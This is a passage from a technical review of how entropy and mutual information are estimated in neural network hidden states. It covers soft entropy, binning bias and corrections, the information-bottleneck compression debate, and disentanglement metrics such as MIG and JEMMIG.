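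Conklin multiplied the cosines by 100 (a temperature of 0.01) regardless of the hidden state's size, which makes networks of different widths difficult to compare. In the Pythia family of language models, hidden states have from 128 to 5,120 coordinates. The typical scaled cosine is about 8.8 for the smallest model and 1.4 for the largest, so the largest model's hidden states spread their weight over more directions. Its entropy could be higher for this reason alone. Conklin also measured blocks of 32 coordinates in each model, which avoids the problem because all the blocks are the same size.

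Conklin and colleagues instead adjust the temperature to the width. They consider a von Mises-Fisher distribution, which is a bell-shaped distribution on the surface of a sphere, with concentration 1/ε. They choose ε so that the Kullback-Leibler divergence of this distribution from a uniform one equals ln m, the largest divergence that m reference directions can register. For large d, the divergence is approximately 1/(2dε²). Setting it equal to ln m gives

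$$\varepsilon\approx\frac{1}{\sqrt{2d\ln m}}$$

For 4,096 dimensions and 100 reference directions, the temperature is about 0.005, so a direction with a cosine of 0.04 gets about seven times the weight of one with a cosine of 0.03. The typical scaled cosine is √(2 ln m), or about 3, at any network width. Conklin and colleagues used more exact bounds to compute the temperature in their experiments, but the approximation shows how it depends on d and m.

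The calibration makes widths comparable, but each hidden state still spreads its weight over several directions. If we use 100 directions and treat the cosines as normally distributed, a single hidden state has an entropy of roughly 2 nats, out of a maximum of 4.6. A network that mapped every input to the same vector would therefore have a normalised entropy of about 0.4 instead of 0. If each token had its own fixed direction, the measured mutual information could not exceed about 2.6 nats, however many tokens there were.

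### Gaussians and random bits

To test soft entropy, Conklin used Gaussian distributions, for which an exact formula gives the differential entropy. The distributions had between 16 and 256 dimensions, and each reported error is an average over 1,000 randomly generated distributions. Conklin compared soft entropy with binning and k-means, using between 10 and 100 bins, clusters or reference directions. Because these methods estimate discrete entropy, Conklin converted the results with a standard histogram formula, which divides the probability of each cell by its width:

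$$\hat h=-\sum_i p_i\log\frac{p_i}{w_i}$$

Binning consistently gave values that were too low, especially in many dimensions, while k-means tended to give values that were too high. Soft entropy was more accurate than binning and slightly less accurate than k-means, particularly in many dimensions, but it had the smallest error with only 100 samples.

Conklin notes that the conversion used in this test may add its own errors, and that Gaussians are a poor model of hidden states. Mixtures of Gaussians would resemble clusters of hidden states more closely, but their differential entropy has no exact formula.

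The conversion also makes it hard to tell how much of the accuracy is due to soft entropy. Doubling every coordinate increases the differential entropy but doesn't change the directions of the vectors, and therefore doesn't change the soft probabilities. The converted estimate can reflect the increase only through the widths in the formula. The test also involves no labels, so it doesn't show how accurate the estimates of regularity and disentanglement are. Those depend on the difference between two entropies, in which errors may cancel or grow. Conklin and colleagues say the estimator has been shown to converge to the true entropy, but this test doesn't establish that. However, they use it only to compare models on the same data and don't claim to measure the entropy of a model's true distribution.

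For those comparisons, it matters more whether the pattern holds when the settings change. Conklin and colleagues repeated their analysis of OLMo2 7B with 50 reference directions instead of 100 and found the same pattern over training, with slightly higher mutual information. The normalisation may explain the difference, since dividing the same number of nats by ln 50 instead of ln 100 increases the result by 18%.

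Nothnagel and Geiger (2026), in *Information Plane Analysis of Binary Neural Networks*, tested the plug-in estimator on discrete data, which needs no conversion. They generated samples of 1,000 vectors of independent bits, with vector lengths from 1 to 20 bits. The true entropy is the number of bits multiplied by the entropy of one bit. The estimate began to fall below the true value at seven or eight bits and levelled off near log₂ 1,000, or 9.97 bits. For vectors of 20 fair bits, which have a true entropy of 20 bits, the estimate was about half the correct value.

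The estimate levels off because nearly every sampled vector is different, so it measures only the sample size. Nothnagel and Geiger conclude that about 800 samples are enough for a layer of seven binary neurons, and 10,000 for a layer of ten. Soft entropy avoids this ceiling because it has only 100 outcomes, while 10,000 texts of up to 512 tokens provide up to five million hidden states. With so much data, sampling error in H(Z) is negligible. It is still a problem for H(Z|L), because many labels have only a few hidden states each.

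### What a finite sample can establish

Paninski (2003) proved that common estimators of information can be arbitrarily wrong even with unlimited data if researchers misapply them, for instance by adding bins as fast as they collect samples. He warned that estimates are likely to stay biased in some conditions even after a correction. But he also showed, in *Estimating Entropy on m Bins Given Fewer Than m Samples*, that there is an estimator that approaches the true entropy as the data grow, even if the number of samples per bin does not.

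Paninski also found that standard confidence intervals greatly understate the error. They reflect how much an estimate varies from sample to sample, but bias shifts every estimate in the same direction. For 20 fair bits, repeated samples of 1,000 vectors would all give values just below 9.97 bits, and the narrow interval around them would be far below the true value of 20. The token regularity of 0.107 in Conklin and Smith has an interval of ±0.001 over ten training runs. The runs agree closely, but a bias common to all ten would not widen the interval.

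McAllester and Stratos (2018) proved in *Formal Limitations on the Measurement of Mutual Information* that any high-confidence lower bound on mutual information, if it makes no assumptions about the data, can grow no faster than the logarithm of the number of samples.

A sample with no repeats gives an intuition for the result. Suppose an analyst draws 1,000 outcomes and all are different. The number of possible outcomes could be infinite, but a sample of 1,000 from just a million equally likely outcomes would also contain no repeats about 61% of the time. The analyst therefore can't rule out an entropy as low as log₂ 1,000,000, or about 20 bits. Doubling this lower limit to 40 bits would require about a million samples with no repeats.

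This limit matters little for token labels, whose entropy is modest compared with the logarithm of several million samples. It becomes important when the label is the entire preceding text, because the mutual information could then be very large. An estimate above the limit may still be correct, but it depends on assumptions about the data.

### Structure that each estimator misses

Rotating a set of points can raise the mutual information measured by binning each coordinate from zero to its maximum, even though the distances between points stay the same. In the earlier example, where the mutual information was zero, "bank" was at (0,0) and (1,1) and "loan" was at (0,1) and (1,0), an XOR arrangement. Rotating these points by 45° around their centre puts "bank" at the two ends of the horizontal axis and "loan" at the two ends of the vertical axis. On the horizontal coordinate, "bank" now always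 has the lowest or highest value and "loan" always has the middle one. With three bins, that coordinate has an entropy of 1.5 bits and an average conditional entropy of 0.5 bits, so the mutual information is 1 bit, the maximum for this example. The vertical coordinate gives the same result.

Conklin and Smith describe their estimator as invariant to linear transformations. This is true if the transformation stretches each coordinate separately, because the bins stretch with the data. It is not true if the transformation mixes coordinates, as a rotation does. A network's next layer can multiply its input by a matrix that reverses the rotation, so two networks can compute the same outputs but have different regularity. Averaging over coordinates also hides whether they repeat the same information. If each of 256 coordinates provides 0.05 bits about the token, they may all provide the same 0.05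 bits, or they may provide far more in combination.

The table shows how the three estimators respond when every hidden state undergoes the same change. The k-means entries are for the case where the starting centres undergo that change too.

| Change | Binning by coordinate | k-means | Soft entropy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Double every coordinate | Same | Same | Same |
| Stretch one coordinate | Same | Can change | Can change |
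| Rotate | Can change | Same | Same on average |
| Add a fixed vector | Same | Same | Can change |

None of the estimates changes if all the hidden states shrink by the same factor. A fall in these entropies therefore means the hidden states have become less evenly distributed, but not necessarily that they occupy a smaller region.

The last row of the table matters for soft entropy because soft entropy measures directions from the origin. Suppose four hidden states lie at (1,0), (−1,0), (0,1) and (0,−1). If we add 100 to the first coordinate of each, all four directions lie within about 0.6° of the horizontal axis, and soft entropy can barely distinguish them. Conklin relates low soft entropy to such crowding into a narrow cone. If the entropy falls during training, the clusters may be changing shape, or the whole set of hidden states may be drifting away from the origin. Subtracting the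 average hidden state before the analysis would help separate these explanations.

Soft entropy also discards the length of each vector. If "bank" always lies at (1,0) and "loan" at (3,0), the soft mutual information is zero, although the first coordinate distinguishes them. Conklin tried a version based on distances instead of angles but dropped it because it was four times slower and used much more memory. Conklin and colleagues defend angles as standard practice in language processing and cite evidence that length mainly reflects how common a word is. If so, discarding length may be harmless for some questions, but not when an analyst is testing whether an apparent encoding of nouns is really an encoding of word frequency.

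The number of reference directions, m, also limits the result, because the mutual information cannot exceed ln m. With 50 directions, disentanglement can be at most 0.55 for the words in Conklin's library. Removing that limit would take about 1,300 directions, and even then the measured value would be lower because each hidden state is spread over several directions.

### Rare labels and shuffled labels

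The bias of the plug-in estimate is worst for rare labels. Suppose hidden states fall into two bins with equal probability, whatever their label, so the true mutual information is zero. If every label occurs only once, each has a measured conditional entropy of zero, and the labels appear to explain the full 1 bit of H(Z). The table gives the average false mutual information when all labels occur equally often and there are enough labels to measure H(Z) accurately.

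| Occurrences of each label | Plug-in estimate, bits | With Miller-Madow correction, bits |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 2 | 0.50 | 0.32 |
| 4 | 0.22 | 0.06 |
| 10 | 0.08 | less than 0.01 |

The correction works well for labels with ten occurrences but has no effect on labels with one, because a single observation fills only one cell, so K − 1 is zero. With more than two bins, each label needs correspondingly more occurrences.

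Neuroscientists met the same difficulty when measuring how much the activity of nerve cells reveals about a stimulus. Panzeri and Treves (1996), in *Analytical estimates of limited sampling biases in different information measures*, calculated the average error so that they could correct for it. A simple version follows from the Miller-Madow formula. A label with n_l occurrences has an error of about (m − 1)/(2n_l) nats in its conditional entropy. Weighting the label by its probability, n_l/n, cancels n_l, so every label contributes the same amount, (m − 1)/(2n). For S labels, after subtracting the error in H(Z), the mutual information is too high by about

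$$\frac{(S-1)(m-1)}{2n}\ \text{nats}$$

With 1,000 labels, 50 cells and 200,000 hidden states, this comes to 0.12 nats. The approximation fails for the rarest words because they don't occur often enough to fill their cells. If the analyst gives all labels equal weight instead, n_l no longer cancels and rare labels dominate the error.

Soft entropy reduces the problem because it spreads even a single hidden state over several directions, which gives a conditional entropy above zero. But one occurrence is still not enough to measure how widely a token's hidden states vary. Conklin and colleagues found that their estimates for labels of one, two or three tokens began to settle by 5,000 texts. Labels of four tokens were too rare for reliable estimates, and some of the values crossed a theoretical bound.

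A shuffled-label baseline measures this bias on the actual data. The analyst shuffles the labels among the hidden states, which preserves how often each label occurs, and recomputes the mutual information. Shuffling removes any real relationship, so the remaining mutual information is due to chance and the estimator. Repeating this perhaps 100 times gives a range of values to compare with the original. If every label occurs twice and there are two equally common bins, the shuffled value is about 0.5 bits, so an original value of 0.5 bits would be no evidence of structure.

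Subtracting the baseline can remove too much. If each of those labels always lands in a single bin, the original estimate of 1 bit is correct, because two occurrences are enough to measure a conditional entropy of zero. Subtracting the shuffled baseline would leave only 0.5 bits. The baseline is therefore better for detecting a relationship than for correcting the estimated size of a strong one.

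The baseline also depends on how the analyst shuffles the labels. If a rare word occurs four times in one document, its hidden states may be similar because of the document's topic. Shuffling labels across the whole collection also breaks the link between word and topic, which makes the baseline too low. To test whether the previous token adds information beyond the current one, the analyst should shuffle previous tokens only among occurrences of the same current token, which preserves the current token's relationship with the hidden state.

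### Newer estimators

Recent methods don't divide the space into cells. Many train a second network, called a critic, to give high scores to genuine pairs of observations and low scores to mismatched ones. The scores give an estimate of mutual information, often a lower bound. The result of McAllester and Stratos also applies to these bounds, so using a more powerful critic doesn't make it possible to certify a large value from a small sample.

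*Accurate Estimation of Mutual Information in High Dimensional Data* (2025) sets out when such methods can succeed. A few underlying variables must account for the relationship, even if the data have many dimensions. The critic must be flexible enough to represent those variables, and there must be enough samples to detect how they depend on each other. The first condition may hold for hidden states and a label such as part of speech, but is less plausible for thousands of separate token labels.

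The same work recommends checking for bias by subsampling, which is also possible with bins. The analyst computes the estimate from all the data and from smaller parts of it, then extrapolates to an unlimited sample. In the two-bin example, where the true mutual information is zero, the estimate was 0.50 bits with two occurrences per label and 0.22 bits with four. If the error is proportional to the inverse of the number of occurrences, extrapolating from these values gives −0.06 bits, which is much closer to zero.

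Other researchers make the problem easier by assuming more about the data. *Mutual Information in High-Dimensional Neural Coding* (2026) studies large groups of nerve cells and assumes that, for a given stimulus, each cell responds independently of the others. Describing 20 cells that are each either active or silent then takes 20 probabilities per stimulus, instead of one for each of about a million patterns. Under this assumption, the remaining uncertainty about the stimulus falls exponentially as the group grows. Hidden states are unlikely to satisfy the assumption, because the surrounding text can change many coordinates together. The XOR arrangement violates it completely, since the two coordinates of "bank" are always equal.

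These methods also need tests on data with a known answer, which is the purpose of collections such as *Multimodal Datasets with Controllable Mutual Information* (2025). The data don't have to be Gaussian, because mutual information stays the same under any reversible transformation of the hidden states. A tester can start with simple clusters whose mutual information with their labels is easy to calculate, then bend and stretch them into more realistic shapes. Unlike Conklin's benchmark, this would test the mutual information directly, without converting to differential entropy.

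## Mutual information with the input in small classifiers

An analyst can use a network's entire input as the label and ask how much of the input a hidden state retains. In small classifiers, the measured information about the input appeared to fall during training, which led to a long dispute. The dispute is also relevant to the other measures, because the main issue was what a binned entropy measures in a network with no randomness.

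### The information bottleneck

Let X be the input, Y the class the network should predict, and Z the hidden state. The information bottleneck, which Tishby and colleagues introduced in 1999, favours representations that retain information about the class and discard the rest of the input. Formally, the best representation minimises

$$I(X;Z)-\beta\,I(Z;Y)$$

The constant β sets how many bits about the input one bit about the class is worth.

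For example, suppose the inputs are the whole numbers from 0 to 7, all equally likely, and the network must classify each as even or odd. A hidden state that identifies the number has 3 bits of information about the input and 1 bit about the class, so the objective is 3 − β. A hidden state that records only whether the number is even has 1 bit of each, so the objective is 1 − β. A hidden state that never changes gives 0. If β is greater than 1, the second is the best of the three. Statisticians call it a minimal sufficient statistic, because it keeps everything that helps to predict the class and nothing else.

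The information plane is a graph with I(X;Z) on the horizontal axis and I(Z;Y) on the vertical axis. Each layer of a network is a point that can move during training. Later layers should never lie above or to the right of earlier ones, because a layer computed from the previous layer can't contain information that the previous layer has lost (the data processing inequality).

### The experiment of 2017

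Schwartz-Ziv and Tishby (2017), in *Opening the black box of Deep Neural Networks via Information*, plotted information planes for networks trained on a small artificial task. Each input has 12 bits, one for each of 12 points spread evenly over a sphere, so there are 4,096 possible inputs. The class depends on a function of the input whose value doesn't change when the sphere rotates. Inputs that can be rotated into each other form a group, and there are 64 such groups. An input's group gives as much information about its class as the full input, so an ideal representation would need to keep at most 6 of the 12 bits of information in the input. The rule that assigns classes is slightly random, so the input provides about 0.99 bits of information about the class instead of 1.

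Most of the networks had fully connected layers of 12, 10, 7, 5, 4, 3 and 2 neurons. Neurons in all but the final layer used the tanh function, whose outputs lie between −1 and 1. Shwartz-Ziv and Tishby divided this range into 30 equal bins for each neuron and treated each combination of bins in a layer as one outcome. They computed the information over all 4,096 inputs rather than a sample, so the binning is the only approximation.

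Shwartz-Ziv and Tishby trained 50 networks, each with different initial weights and a different random 85% of the inputs. During the first few hundred passes through the training data, the layers gained information about the class. Over the thousands of passes that followed, the layers lost information about the input. They called this second phase compression and suggested that it was largely responsible for the absence of overfitting in deep learning. However, when they trained networks on only 5% of the inputs, the second phase also removed information about the class.

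Stochastic gradient descent adjusts the weights using small random batches of examples. In Shwartz-Ziv and Tishby's experiments, different batches mostly changed the weights in similar ways early in training. After about 350 passes through the data, the differences between batches became much larger than the average change, so the weights moved almost at random. They argued that this random movement erases information the network doesn't need for its predictions.

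The information planes come from networks trained on the 12-bit task and a second artificial rule. Conklin and colleagues describe these networks as trained on MNIST, a collection of images of handwritten digits, but Schwartz-Ziv and Tishby used MNIST only to check that the gradients also become mostly random there. They expected compression in larger networks too, but didn't measure it.

### Why the true values cannot change

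These networks are deterministic, so the input fixes the bin and

$$I(X;\mathrm{bin}(Z))=H(\mathrm{bin}(Z))$$

The horizontal axis of these information planes is therefore the entropy of the binned hidden states. If the inputs are continuous, this entropy grows without limit as the bins shrink. *Estimating Information Flow in Deep Neural Networks* (Goldfeld, van den Berg and colleagues, 2018) points out that the true mutual information between continuous inputs and the hidden states of a tanh network is infinite, both before and after training.

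The 12-bit task has only 4,096 inputs, so its mutual information is finite. Tanh never gives two different numbers the same output, so for almost all choices of weights, every input has its own hidden state. The true mutual information is therefore log₂ 4,096, or 12 bits, in every layer throughout training. This holds even for a layer with two neurons, because two real numbers can distinguish 4,096 inputs. Goldfeld and colleagues repeated the 2017 measurement with smaller and smaller bins, and the curves flattened out at 8.3 nats, which is 12 bits.

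The vertical axis, I(Z;Y), has the same problem. If every input in a dataset has its own hidden state, that state contains all the information the input has about the class. Geiger (2020) notes in *On Information Plane Analyses of Neural Network Classifiers* that the true I(Z;Y) then equals I(X;Y), even in an untrained network that guesses at random.

A more general reason is that mutual information doesn't change under invertible transformations. For any invertible functions φ and ψ,

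$$I(X;Z)=I(\varphi(X);\psi(Z))$$

Such a transformation could move the hidden states of one class together or scatter them among those of other classes.

The table shows this for a single neuron and four equally likely inputs, two from class A and two from class B. In every row, the neuron's true mutual information is 2 bits with the input and 1 bit with the class. The last two columns use four bins of width 0.5 between −1 and 1.

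| Arrangement | States of A | States of B | Binned $I(X;Z)$ | Binned $I(Z;Y)$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All close together | 0.1, 0.2 | 0.3, 0.4 | 0 | 0 |
| Spread out | −0.9, −0.3 | 0.3, 0.9 | 2 | 1 |
| Clustered by class | −0.9, −0.8 | 0.8, 0.9 | 1 | 1 |
| Clustered across classes | −0.9, 0.8 | −0.8, 0.9 | 1 | 0 |

A network that moved through the first three rows in order would appear to fit the classes and then compress the input, although neither true value would change. The binned values would change because the states moved relative to the bins.

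Schwartz-Ziv and Tishby considered the invariance of mutual information useful because it let them compare networks whose neurons encode different features. They also acknowledged that, because of this invariance, mutual information alone can't distinguish a simple rule from an essentially random one. They addressed this by adding a little noise and treating the network's final outputs as probabilities. But the hidden layers in their experiment had no noise, so binning was the only source of uncertainty there.

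### Activation functions and generalisation

Saxe, Bansal and colleagues (2019), in *On the information bottleneck theory of deep learning*, tested whether compression was a general feature of training. They reproduced the 2017 result using the original code, then replaced tanh with ReLU, which leaves positive numbers unchanged and sets negative numbers to zero. With ReLU, the measured information about the input rose throughout training, with no compression phase.

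Saxe and colleagues divided the ReLU outputs into 100 bins between the smallest and largest values that occurred during training. If the outputs grow, this choice favours a rising information curve, because small early outputs can fall into only a few of the bins. But they also trained larger networks on MNIST and estimated the information without bins, by assuming a fixed amount of Gaussian noise around each hidden state. They again found compression in the tanh layers but not in the ReLU layers.

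They explained the difference with a model that has one input, one hidden neuron and one output. The input follows a normal distribution with a variance of 1, and a weight multiplies it before the neuron applies tanh. With 30 bins, the two outermost bins contain all outputs beyond about ±0.93. About 9% of outputs fall in these two bins when the weight is 1, about 87% when it is 10, and almost 99% when it is 100. The binned entropy first rises with the weight, as the outputs spread out, and then falls towards 1 bit, as nearly every output approaches −1 or 1. With ReLU, half the inputs give an output of zero, but the other outputs spread further apart as the weight grows, so the entropy keeps rising.

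Saxe and colleagues also found that compression and generalisation (accuracy on new examples) can occur separately:

| | Generalised well | Overfitted |
|---|---|---|
| Compressed | tanh network trained on most of the 12-bit inputs | tanh network trained on 30% of them |
| Did not compress | ReLU network; one linear network | Another linear network |

Saxe and colleagues could calculate mutual information exactly for the linear networks, which have no activation function, after assuming some added noise, so the result can't be due to a poor estimator. This matters because the other side replied in the public review that Saxe and colleagues didn't know how to estimate mutual information correctly, as Lorenzen, Igel and Nielsen (2021) recount in *Information Bottleneck: Exact Analysis of (Quantized) Neural Networks*. That reply is weak if the true value is infinite or constant, because a better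 estimator would only bring the curve closer to that value.

The explanation that randomness in training causes compression also failed a direct test. Saxe and colleagues trained networks with the full dataset at every step, which removes the randomness of small batches, and the tanh networks compressed as before. In networks that didn't compress, the gradients still changed from consistent to mostly random. Saxe and colleagues also identified a gap in the original argument. Random movement of the weights makes it uncertain which weights a training run will end up with, but it doesn't follow that the hidden state of one trained network leaves more uncertainty about the input.

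A network may still need to ignore part of its input to predict well. In another experiment, 30 inputs affected the correct answer and 70 were irrelevant. The network's total information about the input didn't fall, but its information about the irrelevant inputs rose at first and then declined, while it was still learning from the relevant ones. Detecting this selective forgetting requires separate labels for the relevant and irrelevant inputs, because a single value for the whole input would hide it.

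The assumed noise causes another difficulty. Suppose one linear network multiplies its input by 1 in each of its two layers, and another multiplies it by 10 and then by 0.1, so both give the same outputs. If the input and the assumed noise both have a variance of 1, the hidden state's mutual information with the input is 0.5 bits in the first network and 3.3 bits in the second. Saxe and colleagues describe a family of linear networks with this property. Since these networks make identical predictions, the difference in information can't explain how well they generalise.

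### Networks that contain noise

Goldfeld and colleagues added independent Gaussian noise to the output of every hidden neuron during both training and use, rather than only for the analysis. Hidden states that are too close together then become indistinguishable to the next layer, which makes the mutual information finite and lets it change during training.

Small amounts of noise didn't affect performance much. A network without noise made about 50 errors on the MNIST validation images, as did one with a noise standard deviation of 0.05. A network with a standard deviation of 0.5 made about 2,200. To estimate the mutual information with an error of about 10% of the plotted range, the theoretical guarantee required 4 billion samples for one experiment. The experiment used 4 million, after tests showed that more samples didn't change the result.

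A single tanh neuron whose input takes one of four values, −3, −1, 1 or 3, illustrates the source of compression. The first three values belong to one class and the last to the other. At the start, the weight is zero and all four outputs coincide, so the neuron provides no information about the input. As the weight grows, the outputs separate, and then the three from the first class come together again near −1. If the noise is small enough to leave all four outputs distinguishable, the mutual information reaches 2 bits. It then falls to 1.5 bits when two outputs merge and to 0.81 bits when the third joins them. With more noise, the three outputs are never distinguishable, so the information rises without falling as the two classes move apart.

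Goldfeld and colleagues saw the same thing in larger networks. They trained a noisy tanh network on the 12-bit task and tracked a layer with three neurons, whose hidden states they could plot directly. The mutual information rose while the states spread out and fell once they began to gather in the corners of the cube. With a penalty that kept the weights from growing, the states no longer formed tight clusters and the compression almost disappeared. Accuracy on new examples was 98% with the penalty and 97% without it. Without the penalty, the test loss started rising after about 3,200 passes, while two of the layers were still compressing.

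These experiments also show that the activation function does not fully explain compression. A noisy linear network compressed on the 12-bit task because its narrowing layers projected inputs onto fewer dimensions, where they formed clusters. Goldfeld and colleagues constructed a small network that compresses with leaky ReLU, which reduces negative numbers to a tenth of their size instead of setting them to zero. They chose its initial weights to show the effect clearly, so the example shows only that such compression is possible. On the 12-bit task, noisy networks with ordinary ReLU barely compressed.

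### Clustering as the object of measurement

The binned entropy in these experiments rose and fell with the true mutual information of the noisy networks, although the values differed. Goldfeld and colleagues concluded that earlier studies had been measuring clustering. They regard clustering as the phenomenon worth studying, and binned entropy as a way to track it with little computation. Geiger similarly argues that information planes are still useful if researchers interpret them geometrically and take the bin size into account.

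This reply also supports the approach of Conklin and Smith, whose variation and regularity describe the same kind of binned geometry. The binned I(X;Z) is 1 bit for both clustered arrangements in the table above, so it cannot distinguish them. Conklin and Smith address this weakness by using labels. With the class as the label, variation before normalisation is 0 bits when the states cluster by class and 1 bit when they cluster across classes.

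Binned entropy can miss clustering in wide layers. When Goldfeld and colleagues used just two bins per neuron in an image classifier, nearly all 10,000 MNIST images still had different combinations of bins, so the measured entropy stayed close to its maximum of ln 10,000, or 9.21 nats, in every layer throughout training. Yet after one pass through the training data, the distances between hidden states showed clear clustering by class in the last two layers. The entropies of individual neurons also fell slowly. A curve in an information plane can therefore stay flat while the network's representations change, because the bins are too fine for the number of neurons.

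### Networks with binary states

Nothnagel and Geiger trained networks in which each neuron of the fully connected hidden layers outputs only 0 or 1. A layer of ten such neurons has at most 1,024 states, so its mutual information with the input is finite without added noise or binning. If the mutual information falls, some inputs that used to produce different states now produce the same one. They trained 375 networks on the 12-bit task and three image datasets, and mostly restricted their analysis to layers narrow enough for reliable estimates.

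They measured compression as the drop from the highest mutual information during training to the average over the last 50 passes, divided by the highest value. A fall from 8 bits to 6 bits would count as 25%. Compression was at least 25% in most of their experiments on weight decay, a penalty on large weights. In one network trained to 96.8% accuracy on MNIST, the final mutual information was only slightly above log₂ 10, or 3.32 bits. This suggests that most images had collapsed into ten patterns, one for each digit.

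This is better evidence than the earlier plots that networks discard information, but it doesn't confirm the two phases reported in 2017. In the networks whose information planes Nothnagel and Geiger present, information about the input was highest after the first pass, with no initial rise. They suggest that small random weights already give varied binary patterns, whereas in a tanh network such weights produce small outputs that fill only a few bins. If so, the early rise in the tanh plots is at least partly due to binning. Their measure of compression is also generous, because it counts any network whose information ends below its peak, even if it is rising at the end.

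Networks with more compressed representations were not consistently more accurate. Nothnagel and Geiger calculated 19 rank correlations between final mutual information and validation accuracy, each for one layer in a group of similar networks. Twelve were positive and statistically significant, so in those cases networks that retained more information tended to be more accurate. Four were significantly negative, and three were not significant. The correlations on MNIST alone ranged from −0.76 to 0.78.

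Two layers on the 12-bit task had too many neurons for reliable estimates, which casts doubt on two of the positive correlations. Four others come from architectures with one layer whose width varied from two to ten neurons. Two binary neurons have only four states, so they can't separate ten classes, and a narrow layer may reduce both information and accuracy. Even without these six cases, the results are mixed. Nothnagel and Geiger explain that a representation can lose information about the input either because the network has removed irrelevant detail or because it has failed to learn the task, and the amount of information doesn't distinguish the two.

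These estimates required small networks. Lorenzen, Igel and Nielsen had earlier studied networks with up to 32 bits per neuron. On the 12-bit task, their hidden layers compressed with tanh but not with ReLU, and a ReLU network with 8-bit neurons compressed slightly on MNIST. Nothnagel and Geiger point out that a layer of eight 8-bit neurons has about 10¹⁹ possible states, far too many to estimate an entropy reliably from the MNIST images without further assumptions.

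### Recent work on larger networks

Researchers have continued to report both phases in other kinds of networks. *Information-Theoretic Greedy Layer-wise Training for Traffic Sign Recognition* (2025) follows two image classifiers, VGG16 and ResNet10, over 1,000 passes through the training data. It measures each layer's information about the previous layer's output instead of the input, which in a deterministic network is again the entropy of the current layer. This entropy rises and then falls, while information about the class keeps increasing. *Understanding the role of autoencoders for stiff dynamical systems using information theory* (2025) reports a short fitting phase and a longer compression phase in autoencoders, which are networks trained to reconstruct their input. Because of the degeneracy in deterministic networks, a falling curve in either case could reflect a change in geometry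 instead of a loss of information.

Earlier studies give little reason to expect a universal pattern. Of the 20 studies in Geiger's review, five found no compression, including a later paper by Shwartz-Ziv and Alemi, and nine had inconsistent results. Geiger finds the evidence against a causal link between compression and generalisation more convincing than the evidence for one.

Spiridonov, Rahmansetayesh and Baldi (2026), in *Layer-wise Input Recoverability in Deep Neural Networks*, train a decoder to reconstruct a convolutional layer's small input patches from its outputs, instead of estimating mutual information. They measure the share of the patches' variance that the decoder recovers. The main decoder is linear, so it can undo a rotation of the hidden states but not every invertible transformation. The result therefore depends on how the information is arranged as well as on whether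 it is present.

Spiridonov and colleagues applied this method to nine image classifiers. In seven of them, recoverability fell from about 1 in the first layer that combines neighbouring positions to between 0.1 and 0.4 in the last such layer. Much of this decline comes from the architecture, because layers with few outputs relative to the variety of their inputs can't preserve everything. To separate the effect of training, they compared each trained layer with a random layer of the same shape that received the same patches. Training raised recoverability in some networks and lowered it in others.

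## Experiments where the generating factors are known

When experimenters generate the data themselves, every input has a complete set of correct labels. This makes it easier to tell whether a network has dropped irrelevant detail or failed to learn. Researchers have done this with image models, using pictures built from a few factors such as shape and position, and with pairs of networks that develop a code for describing simple meanings.

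### The mutual information gap

In dSprites, a standard dataset of artificial images, each image shows one of 3 shapes at one of 6 sizes, 40 rotations, 32 horizontal positions and 32 vertical positions. All 737,280 combinations are equally common, so the factors are independent. A variational autoencoder compresses such an image into a few numbers before reconstructing it, and its encoder outputs a probability distribution for each number instead of a fixed value. A representation is disentangled if each number, or coordinate, represents a single factor.

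Chen, Li and colleagues (2018), in *Isolating Sources of Disentanglement in VAEs*, proposed the mutual information gap (MIG) to measure this. Let L_k be the k-th factor and Z_j the j-th coordinate. For each factor, the analyst finds the coordinate j_k with the most information about it, subtracts the information in the runner-up, and divides by the entropy of the factor. The MIG is the average over all K factors, and lies between 0 and 1:

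$$\mathrm{MIG}=\frac{1}{K}\sum_{k=1}^{K}\frac{I(Z_{j_k};L_k)-\max_{j\neq j_k}I(Z_j;L_k)}{H(L_k)}$$

For example, suppose each image shows a square or a heart, on the left or on the right, and all four combinations are equally likely. Each factor then has an entropy of 1 bit. The representation's first coordinate is −1 for squares and 1 for hearts, and its second is −1 for left and 1 for right. *How to Not Measure Disentanglement* (2019) describes the calculation using a matrix of informativeness. With one row per coordinate and one column per factor, the rows here are (1, 0) and (0, 1), so both factors have a gap of 1 bit and the MIG is 1.

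If these points are rotated by 45°, the first coordinate is 0 for half the images and takes its lowest and highest values for a quarter each. Its entropy is 1.5 bits, or 1 bit once the shape is known, so it contains 0.5 bits of information about the shape. The other three entries in the matrix are also 0.5, so the MIG is 0. Chen and colleagues subtract the second-highest value partly to penalise rotated representations like this one, and partly to penalise redundancy. If the unrotated representation had a third coordinate that also encoded the shape, the gap for shape would be 0 and the MIG would be 0.5.

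### Two meanings of disentanglement

Conklin and Smith use the same word for the separation of label clusters, which they measure with the Jensen-Shannon divergence. The rotated representation scores 1 on that measure for both shape and position. Each of the four kinds of image still has its own point, so the whole vector identifies both factors even though neither coordinate does alone.

The reverse case, a MIG of 1 with overlapping clusters, is impossible if both measures use the same labels and the analyst considers whole vectors, because a factor determined by one coordinate is also determined by the whole vector. But the MIG covers only the factors that the analyst scores. Chen and colleagues scored size, rotation and the two positions in dSprites, and treated the three shapes as noise. A model that gave each scored factor its own coordinate and discarded shape would have a MIG of 1.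 With shape as the label, the three clusters would coincide and their disentanglement would be 0.

Averaging over coordinates, as Conklin and Smith did in 2024, can produce a similar conflict even with the same labels. Suppose each of ten independent factors has its own coordinate. The clusters for any one factor separate completely on one coordinate and coincide on the other nine, so the average disentanglement is 0.1, although the MIG is 1.

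A high MIG doesn't guarantee that each coordinate represents only one factor, either. *FAVAE* (2019) points out that the score can be high when a model puts all the information into one coordinate. In the example with squares and hearts, the first coordinate could take four values, one for each combination, while the second stayed constant. The matrix would then have rows (1, 1) and (0, 0), and the MIG would be 1.

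Do and Tran (2019), in *Theory and Evaluation Metrics for Learning Disentangled Representations*, proposed a measure that detects this, which they call JEMMIG:

$$\mathrm{JEMMIG}(L_k)=H(Z_{j_k},L_k)-I(Z_{j_k};L_k)+\max_{j\neq j_k}I(Z_j;L_k)$$

Lower values are better. The joint entropy in the first term is large if the best coordinate for a factor also varies for other reasons. The table compares the measures, averaged over shape and position.

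| Arrangement | MIG | JEMMIG, bits | Disentanglement of label clusters |
|---|---|---|---|
| One factor per coordinate | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| The same, with a copy of the shape coordinate | 0.5 | 0.5 | 1 |
| Rotated by 45° | 0 | 2 | 1 |
| Both factors in one coordinate | 1 | 1 | 1 |

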